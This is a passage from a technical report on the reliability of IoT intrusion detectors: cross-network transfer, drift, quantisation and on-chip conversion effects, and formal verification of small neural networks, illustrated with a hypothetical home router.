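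The researchers had replaced exact port numbers with broad categories because models are known to use port numbers as a shortcut, but the models used the categories as a shortcut instead. This is good evidence that making a feature coarser does not remove a shortcut.

It is less convincing as a full explanation of the failure. If the tree had lost its main sign of an attack, one would expect it to miss attacks, but on WUSTL-IIoT it flagged 98% of them, along with almost everything else. Hakim and colleagues also didn't train a version without port information, which would have tested their explanation directly.

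### What the scores amount to

On WUSTL-IIoT, the tree had a precision of 7.2% and an F1 of 0.134. Attacks made up 7.3% of the records, so a detector that flagged every record would have had about the same precision and a slightly higher F1 of 0.136.

The false-positive rate makes this clearer. Hakim and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from the accuracy a, the recall r and the attack share b:

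f = 1 − (a − b × r) / (1 − b)

For the tree, this gives 1 − (0.078 − 0.073 × 0.976) / 0.927, or about 99%. The table shows the results for all four models with the natural mix of traffic.

| Model | Gotham: attacks flagged | Gotham: harmless records flagged | WUSTL-IIoT: attacks flagged | WUSTL-IIoT: harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 56% | 98% | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
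| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

On Gotham, the tree did no better than chance, while the recurrent network could still partly tell attacks from harmless traffic. On WUSTL-IIoT, none of the models could tell them apart, and three flagged harmless records much more often than attacks.

Hakim and colleagues conclude that the way researchers evaluate a detector can reverse which network appears harder, which is another conclusion that these numbers don't support. They tested each model on a second sample from each network, which they describe as balanced between attacks and harmless traffic. Every model had a higher F1 on WUSTL-IIoT than on Gotham with the balanced samples, and a lower one with the natural samples.

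The reported scores show that the samples were not balanced. A model's errors consist of missed attacks, which are a share b × (1 − r) of all records, and false alarms, which are a share b × r × (1/p − 1), where p is precision. Together they equal 1 − a. Solving for the attack share gives:

b = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

For the tree on the "balanced" WUSTL-IIoT sample, a and p are both 0.363 and r is 0.976, so b is 0.637 / 1.737, or about 37%. The scores of the other three models also give 37%. On the "balanced" Gotham sample, the scores of all four models give about 10%. As a check, the formula returns the published attack shares for the natural samples, 7.3% and 10.6%.

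The attack share on WUSTL-IIoT changed from 37% to 7%, while on Gotham it hardly changed. F1 rises with the attack share, even for a detector that flags everything, which caused much of the apparent reversal. If both samples had really been half attacks, with the recall and false-positive rates in the table, the tree (0.66 against 0.53) and the convolutional network (0.54 against 0.49) would have scored higher on WUSTL-IIoT, and the other two models would have scored higher on Gotham. The gap between the two columns for each network doesn't depend on the attack share, and by that measure WUSTL-IIoT was harder for every model.

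That may have as much to do with how the data was recorded as with the network. WUSTL-IIoT has no information about connection flags, so Hakim and colleagues set all four flags to zero. Its records also summarise whole flows, while the models had trained on single packets. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the missing flags from that of other differences. The models also had little information to use, with only sixteen coarse inputs. A detector with richer features might transfer better, or it might learn more shortcuts.

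Differences in how tools record traffic are also a practical problem. Barrett and colleagues point out that two tools can define a flow differently or use different timeouts, so features with the same name can have different values. If the hypothetical router's firmware counts flows differently from the vendor's training software, the classifier could fail even in the vendor's own laboratory.

### Other transfers between networks

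Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained models on either UNSW-NB15 or TON_IoT, a dataset of IoT traffic, and tested them on the other. A random forest had 95% and 99.8% accuracy when tested on the same dataset it was trained on. With the seven features that the datasets share, its accuracy on the other dataset fell below 40% in both directions. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had 78% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. Flagging every record would have done just as well, because the formula for the attack share shows that 78% of the TON_IoT test records were attacks.

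Training on several networks at once may help. *AI-Powered Cybersecurity Models for Training and Testing IoT Devices* (2025) describes models trained on four merged IoT datasets and tested on a fifth, ACI-IoT. XGBoost had an AUC of at least 0.97 for every class of traffic. This is the most favourable result for transfer between public IoT datasets among these studies, but the test data was not completely new. ACI-IoT lacked two of the attack classes, so the researchers added samples of them from the same sources as the training data.

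A buyer also can't tell from a high AUC how many false alarms the detector would raise on the new network with a threshold chosen beforehand. Merging datasets didn't help every model. A support vector machine had an AUC of 0.214 on the new data for attacks in which someone secretly intercepts a connection, far below the 0.5 of random guessing.

### Changes over time

A detector that works in a home today may not work there in two years. The owner buys new devices, manufacturers release new firmware, and a heating controller behaves differently in winter and summer.

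*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 types of device in a laboratory for more than two years. Its random forest identifies which type of device sent a flow. It doesn't look for attacks, but it uses flow statistics similar to those used by attack detectors. Trained on traffic from October to December 2021, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.974 on other flows from the same months. Its score on later traffic began to fall around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in late 2023.

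The average hides large differences between devices. Recall stayed stable for six types, declined for eleven, and dropped and later recovered for four. The forest became much worse at recognising one smart-home hub in late February 2023 and better again in early August, although nobody had changed the model. A single check after a year could therefore make the model look more or less reliable than it is.

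Retraining every week with correct labels for all new traffic almost completely removed the decline, but it required about 33,000 labelled flows a week. Researchers can label flows in a laboratory because they know which device sent each one, but nobody in an ordinary home knows which flows are attacks.

A monitor that warns of changes without needing labels would be useful, but it also raises false alarms. Azizi and colleagues built one that flags a flow if any of its 22 features falls outside the usual range for the device type. It flagged 77% of the flows that the forest misidentified. In the first six months, it also flagged 29% of the flows that the forest got right. Each range leaves out up to 1% of normal values, which alone could cause the monitor to flag about 20% of normal flows if the 22 features were independent (1 − 0.99²²).

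*Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda, 2025) tested detectors on sudden changes by joining traffic from different IoT datasets into streams with four phases, each with a different attack. A random forest trained only on the first phase averaged an F1 of 0.638. An adaptive forest, which replaces trees that start to fail, averaged 0.988. However, the adaptive forest received the correct label for every record immediately after classifying it, which would not happen in deployment.

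Carnier and colleagues also found in early tests that, when all four phases came from the same dataset, the fixed forest performed well on attacks it had not been trained on. They attributed this to testbeds with few devices and repetitive traffic. A developer who tests for drift within one such dataset could easily conclude that there is none.

Firmware updates are at least partly predictable. *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a rule for handling changes in a device's traffic. If the manufacturer has just released a new version, the system treats the change as an update and retrains the model. If not, someone checks the device. The rule would save a lot of work, but if an attacker took over a device just after an update, the system could accept the malicious traffic as normal.

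### Fitting the detector to one device or one site

The best results come from detectors that only have to work in a limited setting. A smart plug, for example, does only a few things on a network, which makes the task easier for a detector trained only on normal traffic.

In *Closing the Loop*, Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026) built such a detector for a single test device. It reached an AUC of 0.9964 and caught all 24 attack scenarios (eight types of attack, each at three intensities). It needed about 43 times less training data than the design they based it on.

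The harmless traffic in this test came from a program that made seven kinds of routine request, such as looking up an address or checking the time. A real camera with an owner and a phone app would probably produce less regular traffic. A false alarm would also have serious consequences, because the system acts without a person confirming the alarm. It disconnects the device within about a third of a second and revokes its certificate, which stops it from rejoining the network. Korkmaz and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the response and leave the question of other devices open.

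Barrett and colleagues trained a detector on one set of recordings from their ten-device network and tested it on another set from the same network, which included a new kind of attack. The system checks whether incoming flows still resemble the training data, and retrains on recent labelled traffic if too many do not. Its F1 score was above 0.999.

They also report that one version of the system, trained on UNSW-NB15, scored 0.993 on the smart-home recordings without retraining, which goes against most of the evidence on transfer. This is probably because most of the attacks were floods, which send so much traffic that they stand out on almost any network. The system can also reject flows when its confidence is low, so a fair comparison with other detectors would have to include the share it rejected. Still, the result suggests that a vendor could sell a flood detector for unfamiliar homes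 with more confidence than a general attack detector.

For the hypothetical router, the simplest local adjustment would be to record harmless traffic in each home and set the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of it. The false-positive rate may not stay at 1%, however. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, thresholds set for a 1% rate on earlier traffic produced 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic from the same recordings, or about 50% more false alarms. A new threshold also helps only if attacks still tend to score higher than harmless flows, and the results on WUSTL-IIoT suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

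Retraining on local examples is more powerful but less predictable. Hakim and colleagues retrained their models on small amounts of labelled traffic from Gotham. The recurrent network improved to an F1 of 0.585 with 2,961 records, but reached only 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree didn't improve until it had 14,805 records, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network barely improved, and the convolutional network didn't improve at all.

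The tree had an advantage because the researchers rebuilt it from the old and new data together, whereas they trained the neural networks further on the new data alone. All four models probably benefited from the small number of possible inputs, since many of the same inputs must have appeared in both the local training records and the test records. Even so, the best score was far below the 0.97 the models had reached on their original network, and few households could label 14,805 records.

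The retail brand could avoid some of this by testing before it sells the router. Its reliability requirement was that 95 out of 100 homes stay within the limit of one false alarm a month. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would need to test 59 randomly chosen homes and find none over the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The test would have to run long enough to include a few firmware updates and a change of season. It would measure only false alarms, so to measure recall as well, the brand would have to launch attacks in those homes, with the owners' permission.

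## Is the model on the chip the model that was tested?

The recall and false-positive rate in the router example come from the model the vendor trained and tested on a computer, but the router runs a converted copy. Vendors can rarely skip conversion. The original may not fit in memory, and many accelerators for small devices, such as Google's Coral Edge TPU, support only quantised networks (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, *Breaking TinyML*, 2026). A good copy has about the same average accuracy as the original, but some of its decisions differ. For a detector of rare events, a few changed decisions can cause many more false alarms.

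### Export and merging

Conversion starts with export, which writes the network out as a list of mathematical operations. The chip needs code for every operation on the list. *SIDE* (2026), a project to detect impostor sensors from their readings, could not convert its preferred model, an LSTM (a type of network for sequences), because TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers had no code for the LSTM operation. A team in this position has to rewrite the operation or use another model, and then test again.

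The converter also merges layers. In many networks, one layer computes w × x + b and the next subtracts a constant m, multiplies by g and adds h. A single layer with weight g × w and constant g × (b − m) + h gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding errors.

These steps can leave a model's decisions unchanged. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools. In 34 conversions that kept the numbers in full 32-bit floating point, the usual format for training, every decision on up to 7,854 test inputs stayed the same. One tool, NVIDIA's TensorRT, shortens some numbers by default, which changed nine decisions on one of the models.

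### Quantising a weight

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* (LiteRT is the new name of TensorFlow Lite) gives the formula for turning a quantised integer back into a real number:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the gap between neighbouring values, and the zero point is the integer that represents zero. Weights use integers from −127 to 127, with a zero point of 0.

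If the largest weight in a group is 0.635, the scale is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.3172 is then 63.44 steps, which rounds to 63, so the chip uses 0.315. A weight of 0.002 becomes zero. If merging has raised the largest weight in the group to 6.35, the scale is 0.05 and a weight of 0.3172 becomes 0.30. Giving each output channel of a layer its own scale limits this rounding error, and Google reports that it greatly improves accuracy.

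The converter can read the range of the weights from the file, but the range of the values that the network computes depends on the input. The converter therefore usually runs some sample inputs, called calibration data, and records the range of the results. For example, a detector might take packets per second as an input. If the calibration data only go up to 1,000, the converted model clips a flood of 50,000 packets per second to 1,000, the same value as a fast download. If the data include the flood, the values that the model can represent are about 196 packets per second apart, and any rate below 98 rounds to zero.

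The method for choosing the quantisation range also affects accuracy. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes an aerial person detector for very low-power hardware. Its average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, was 0.702 before quantisation. After quantisation, the same weights scored 0.694 when the range ran from the smallest to the largest value in the calibration data, and 0.361 when it was set with a moving average, the software library's default method.

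*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports the opposite result for another object detector, DETR. The smallest-to-largest method reduced DETR's score from 0.421 to 0.265, while a chip maker's compiler that used a moving average caused no loss. Shin attributes the loss to extreme values, which stretch the range and make every step coarser. The two conversions also differed in other ways, such as how they sized the images, but neither method is a safe default.

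Even calibrating with a new random sample of images can change a model's predictions. Rane calibrated the same image classifier twice with the same tool, using a different random sample of 256 training images each time. The two versions classified 3.44% of the test images differently.

### Why a threshold of 0.9999 stops working

Scores have a fixed format in Google's specification. For the two functions that usually produce probabilities, softmax and logistic, the scale is 1/256 and the zero point is −128. A score of 0.85 is 217.6 steps above zero, which rounds to 218. The chip stores it as 218 − 128 = 90, which converts back to 0.852. The largest integer is 127, so the highest possible score is:

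(127 + 128) / 256 = 255 / 256 ≈ 0.996

Conversion to the 8-bit format turns every original score above about 0.994 into 0.996. If the vendor chose a threshold of 0.9999 on the original model and the firmware compares the converted score with it, the detector never raises an alarm. If the firmware first converts the threshold to the same format, the threshold also becomes 0.996, and the detector raises an alarm for every input that originally scored above about 0.994.

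Detectors of rare events often need thresholds this high to keep false alarms down. Suppose 95% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless flows score above 0.994, and one flow in 10,000 is an attack. Precision at the highest usable threshold is then about 16%. The original model might have separated the attacks from the harmless flows in this group, but the converted model gives them all the same score, so an app can't list the most suspicious alarms first.

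One remedy is to use the logistic function's input, x, instead of its output, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A score of 0.996 corresponds to an x of about 5.5, and 0.9999 to about 9.2. An 8-bit format that covers −16 to 16 in steps of 0.125 has about 29 steps between those two values of x. Developers can also leave the last layers in floating point, if the chip supports it.

The threshold may also be coarse. The wake-word detector in ESPHome, open-source firmware for smart-home devices, stores its threshold as an 8-bit number, with the range 0 to 1 scaled to 0 to 255. The highest threshold below 1 that it can store is therefore 254/255, or about 0.996.

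A badly chosen quantisation scale can disable a detector. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a network that finds cucumbers in camera images, quantised to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. Box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 shared one scale with steps of 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 was rounded to zero and the network found no cucumbers in any image. This version was also the fastest on that board, so a speed test alone would have favoured it. Leaving the last layers in floating point restored the detections.

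*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports the same symptom in a litter detector. The converted model gave plausible coordinates, but all its scores were zero. The researchers did not trace the cause.

### One file on different chips

Compilation selects the routines that do the arithmetic on a particular chip. Chip makers don't all follow the same rules for this arithmetic. The scheme in NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, for example, has no zero point and rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one. Google accepts that hardware may deviate slightly from its specification and offers no hard guarantees about the results.

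Shin ran the same 8-bit image classifier, with the same scales, on five pairs of devices and compared their decisions on 1,000 images. Two boards that used the same integer routines agreed on every image. The other four pairs, which used different routines, agreed on 958 to 965 images. The floating-point version gave the same decisions on all the devices.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found no such differences between Raspberry Pi boards. They ran two 8-bit image classifiers on two generations of the board, whose processors almost certainly used different routines. Each classifier's outputs were identical to the last bit on both generations for all 500 images. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the total does not overflow.

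According to Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, some PC processors have an instruction that adds two products but can't store a result above 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor cuts it to 32,767. The ARM processors on the Raspberry Pi boards keep the full sum. A vendor that tests the 8-bit model file on an office PC may therefore get different results from those the ARM chip produces in the product.

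The two studies conflict on whether the Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76, two ARM processor designs, produce the same decisions when both run software called ONNX Runtime. Shin found that 35 decisions per 1,000 differed, while Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differences with a smaller network. The different networks or software versions may explain this, but a manufacturer can't rely on the processor's name to predict whether two devices will make the same decisions.

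Some failures produce no error message. When Shin supplied a quantised model to a Qualcomm accelerator, the accelerator ignored the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantising with Qualcomm's tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. A compiler from another chip maker, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file, which is inconvenient but much safer.

### Images and packets before they reach the model

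A device has to prepare its inputs the same way the training software did. Shin changed only how the software resized and cropped the images, and accuracy fell by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the loss from quantisation. Rane also warns that a program that reads LiteRT's stored output integer as the score gets the raw code, for example 90 instead of 0.85.

In traffic detectors, another device may prepare the model's input. In *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025), a gateway groups packets into sessions and a microcontroller classifies them. An update to the gateway could therefore change the detector's decisions even if the model file stays the same.

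Most measurements of conversion don't include the effect of the camera. Rane and the cucumber researchers gave every system the same stored images, which isolates the effect of conversion but doesn't show how a different lens or image sensor would affect the results. A manufacturer that switches to a cheaper camera module needs to test the model again with images from that module.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

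Rane's results with 8-bit models show how little average accuracy reveals. The table gives a selection.

| Image classifier | Conversion tool | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% |
| ResNet 50 | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | −2.76 | 10.68% |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | −84.25 | 98.13% |

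In the first row, about 320 of the 7,854 decisions changed. Conversion corrected 102 of the original model's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so the total number of mistakes rose by only 12. In the other 104 or so cases, one wrong answer replaced another.

MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, the two networks designed for efficiency, lost accuracy with all four tools. That is a bad sign for small devices, although Rane used each tool's standard settings, and tuned settings would probably do better. Rane also ran the tests on PC hardware, so the figures may differ on phones and microcontrollers. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra measured similar changes on real boards, where 6.8% and 8.0% of decisions differed from those of the floating-point models.

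In conversions that preserved accuracy, the decisions that changed were mostly close calls. With DeiT, 84% of the changed decisions were on the tenth of images where the original model's two highest probabilities were closest. For a detector, the comparable inputs are those that score near the alarm threshold.

In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) quantised a detector of traffic floods for industrial networks. On the CICIoT23 dataset, 99.99% of the detector's decisions stayed the same and accuracy changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.965% to 1.082%.

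Attacks made up 97% of the test data, so the harmless traffic hardly affected the average. On the 12,019 harmless samples, false alarms rose from about 116 to 130. Alemayehu and colleagues' gateway handled 340 flows a second, and if nearly all were harmless, the higher rate would mean about 1,400 more false alarms an hour. Fourteen extra alarms are too few for a precise estimate, especially as neighbouring samples overlap, but the researchers sensibly advise choosing the threshold again after quantisation.

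They made this comparison on a computer. The file on their Siemens gateway came from a different conversion tool and an earlier model, which they trained before adopting their stricter tests. They disclose this and say they still have to repeat the comparison for the gateway's tool.

Other small detectors lose little performance on average when converted. *A Quantized VAE-MLP Botnet Detection Model* (2025) reports that quantising the model after training had a negligible effect on performance on two IoT datasets. In *ML-Based Preamble Collision Detection in the Random Access Procedure* (2025), a network that detects when cellular devices transmit the same opening signal kept its precision of 99.97%, and its recall fell only from 97.49% to 97.41%. The encrypted-traffic classifier lost a moderate amount of accuracy but recovered most of it when the researchers simulated quantisation during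 training.

The losses can also be uneven. In Shin's tests, quantisation cut DETR's overall score by about 43% and its score for small objects by 77% to 85%. A security camera with a model like this could still recognise a person at the door but miss one at the end of the garden. Separate averages for each class or object size would reveal such differences, but Rane's study doesn't include them.

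In *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025), a server and an Arduino board both ranked the right animal first in 61.1% of searches. But mean average precision, which also counts matches further down the list, was 50.1% on the server and 45.6% on the board. The board's model file was 23 times smaller, and 8-bit numbers account for only a factor of four, so quantisation may not be the only cause of the drop in precision.

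### Changes after the sale

An over-the-air update can replace the model, the threshold or the software that prepares the inputs. If it replaces only one of them, the resulting combination may be untested. Even an update that leaves the trained weights unchanged can change the detector's decisions if the vendor repeats the conversion with new calibration data, as Rane's two versions show.

Devices of the same type can also end up with different models. According to ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word* documentation, developers can specify a model by linking to the latest version in a public repository, so two people who build the firmware from the same settings a month apart may get different models. Each device also stores which of its models the owner has switched on. The hardware varies too, because fleets accumulate devices over many years, as Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note.

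Suppose an update cuts a router's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.0033%, but 15% of the routers never install it. If each router checks 1,000 flows a day, one with the update raises about one false alarm a month, and one without it raises one every two days. The routers without the update cause about 73% of all false alarms. The support desk can discover this only if each alarm report includes the model version.

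Memory faults can alter a model without any update. The weight stored as 63 is 00111111 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes it to 62 and lowers the weight slightly, from 0.315 to 0.310, but flipping the first bit changes it to −65 and the weight to −0.325. A fault in a scale can do more harm, because it affects every weight in the group. Firmware can detect such changes in flash by regularly recomputing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, but this does not cover values already copied to RAM.

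### Checking the final file

The most direct check is to run the same inputs through the original model and the final file on the chip, and compare the answers one by one. Shin recommends repeating this for every type of chip. The log should also record which routines ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once requested a particular set of routines, and the software accepted the request but ran a different set without an error message.

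A short list of inputs may be enough to find a problem. Before converting anything, Rane selected the 200 images on which the original model was least certain. All 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test also changed at least one decision on these images. The exact floating-point conversions changed no decisions on them. A random set of 200 images missed about one in twenty of the altered versions.

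The list can't be a simple pass-or-fail test, because every 8-bit image classifier in Rane's main comparison would fail, so the manufacturer has to decide which changes are acceptable. For a detector, the list should include attacks and harmless inputs that score close to the alarm threshold. Measuring the final file's false-positive rate requires a separate, larger set of harmless traffic.

Even on the slowest hardware in Chehade and colleagues' tests, the 32,000 harmless flows from the earlier example would take only about ten minutes to run. A small manufacturer's larger expenses would be keeping a test board for each version of the hardware and paying an engineer to repeat the test for each release. With three types of chip and four releases a year, the manufacturer would need twelve rounds of testing a year.

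The retail brand in the router example also lacks the original model. Instead of handing over the model, the vendor could run it on all 1,024 possible inputs and supply the answers in a file of about a kilobyte. The brand could then check its own router's decision on every input against the file in about twenty seconds.

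## What can be proved or tested about a small model?

The vendor's file of 1,024 answers lets the retail brand check that its router makes the same decisions as the original model, but not whether those decisions are right. To find out more, the brand can ask for a mathematical proof, test the router on ordinary traffic, try to fool it, or monitor it in use. Only a proof covers untried inputs, but someone first has to write down what the model should do with them.

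### What a proof covers

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a requirement as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. If the requirement is false, the verifier should return a counterexample.

The most common requirement is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a given size alters the decision. For a classifier f, an example x* and a limit ε, it is:

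f(x) = f(x*) for every x in which each number differs from the one in x* by at most ε

In a doorbell camera, x* could be a photograph of a visitor and ε could be three brightness levels out of 255. The photograph has 96 × 96 pixels, and each can take up to seven values, so one proof can cover as many as 7⁹²¹⁶ images. But if the visitor steps to the left, many pixels change by far more than three levels, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't show that the classifier was right about the original photograph.

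Each new photograph needs its own proof. If a verifier succeeds on 95 out of 100 photographs, the 95% is an estimate from a sample, with the same uncertainty as any other test result.

### How a verifier finds a proof

Many small networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network computes

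score = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

where x is the change in one input and a positive score means "harmless". The requirement is that the score stays positive for every x from −1 to 1.

Bound propagation works out the range of each intermediate result. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower bound is negative, so this method can't prove the requirement. It allows both terms to be 1 at once, which is impossible.

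Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is zero and the score is at least 0.5. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the score is again at least 0.5. The requirement therefore holds for every x.

The leading verifiers combine the two steps in a method called branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that exact methods, which translate the whole network into one logical or optimisation problem, become too slow on large networks, while approximate bounds are quick to compute but can fail to prove a true requirement. Branch and bound therefore starts with approximate bounds and splits the problem only where they are inconclusive. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out,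 so verifiers use rules of thumb to rule out cases early.

Small networks have fewer cases to check. The feed-forward traffic detector that Hakim and colleagues built has 24 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so there are at most 2²⁴ (about 17 million) combinations. For each combination, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly.

### How hard the problem is in general

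Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with exact rational weights and requirements written as linear inequalities. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, credit the proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange.

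Verifying quantised networks appears to be harder still. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers believe that some of these problems are harder than anything in NP.

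The result depends on two conditions. The requirement must be written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the output, and the number of bits per value must be given in the problem as a binary numeral. Twenty binary digits can describe a width of about a million bits. The proof relies on widths this large, which a chip that calculates with 8-bit numbers doesn't have.

Alsmann and colleagues worked out what happens when the conditions change:

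| Network | Linear requirements | Bit-vector requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational weights and arithmetic | NP-complete | not covered |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, to be quantised to a fixed-point width stated in the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The paper attributes the extra difficulty to the richer requirements, not to quantisation. Its table only partly supports this, since bit-vector requirements make no difference when the network is already quantised. In any case, the file on a microcontroller belongs in the table's middle row, so the PSPACE result is no reason to think the file is harder to verify than the original network.

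These results describe how the worst case grows with the size of the problem, but they don't predict how long a particular small model will take to check. Henzinger and colleagues also tested a 6-bit classifier of handwritten digits with 52,650 parameters, and their solver settled far fewer cases when larger changes to the image were permitted. When each pixel could change by one level, it proved or disproved robustness for all 99 images checked. When each could change by four levels, it settled only 54 of 97 before the time ran out. On pictures of clothing, it settled 76 of 87 with one-level changes and 18 of 44 with four-level changes.

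### A proof about the wrong arithmetic

Most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the quantised model that the router runs. Suppose the original model raises an alarm when 0.3172 × x − 0.316 is positive. It does so for every x from 1 to 1.003, which is easy to prove. Quantisation with a step of 0.005 changes the weight to 0.315, and the converted model then raises no alarm for any x in that range, even if nothing else is rounded.

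Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to results from two verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that the computed result also depends on the precision and the order of additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where the 1 is lost to rounding.

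A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Szász and colleagues argue that existing verifiers are sound only for the theoretical network. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. An honest vendor would not build such a network, but a proof about the theoretical network gives no protection against a vendor who does.

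Small chips have an advantage here because their integer sums don't depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold on the device. The verifier would still have to reproduce exactly how each type of chip rounds and clips values.

Another approach is to bound how much quantisation can change the output, which is the subject of *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). Suppose the original model's score is at least 0.5 above the alarm threshold for every input in a set, and quantisation changes the score by at most 0.1. The quantised model must then also raise an alarm for every input in that set.

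### What current verifiers can handle

The best public comparison of verification tools is an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 groups of problems. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and time limits were often a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

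The size of the largest networks makes these tools look more powerful than they are. In some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network, only a single pixel can change. Another group of problems tests indoor object recognition with camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a doorbell moves when someone slams the door.

None of the 25 groups involves classifying network flows as attacks or harmless. The closest are a malware classifier and a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites work that extends the techniques to object detectors, quantised networks and network intrusion detection. But Alsmann and colleagues observe that current tools still assume idealised real-number arithmetic, so a manufacturer can't just run one on an 8-bit file and expect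 a proof about the chip.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, three of the seven tools gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples worked on one machine but failed on another because of rounding. When the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of tools with faulty answers rose to five. Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check. Until then, a certificate should at least list the tool, its version and the exact file.

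Hakim and colleagues' feed-forward network has 426 parameters. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs each, and researchers have tested verifiers on them for years. Verifiers should easily handle a traffic detector this small, provided that somebody can state a useful requirement.

### Listing every decision

The hypothetical router doesn't need a verifier at all, because the brand can run all 1,024 inputs and store the answers in a list.

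This works because the inputs are coarse; the model's size matters little. If a detector instead took three 8-bit numbers, it would have about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running them all on the slowest hardware in Chehade and colleagues' tests would take about three and a half days. With four such numbers, it would take two and a half years. A PC could run them faster, but it would have to reproduce the chip's arithmetic exactly. A detector that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

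With the list, the brand can determine whether the detector meets any requirement expressed in terms of the 1,024 inputs. For instance, it can check whether changing one field ever alters the decision. Each input has 13 neighbours that differ in one field (one for each of the four flags, and three each for the source port, the destination port and the protocol), which makes 6,656 pairs to compare. It makes sense to require that the decision stay the same only around selected examples. Any input can be turned into any other by changing one field at a time, so a detector that gave the same answer within every pair would give the same answer to all inputs.

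Combined with traffic counts, the list also gives error rates. If hᵢ is the share of a home's harmless flows with input i, and aᵢ is the same share for attacks, then

false-positive rate = sum of hᵢ over all flagged inputs

recall = sum of aᵢ over all flagged inputs

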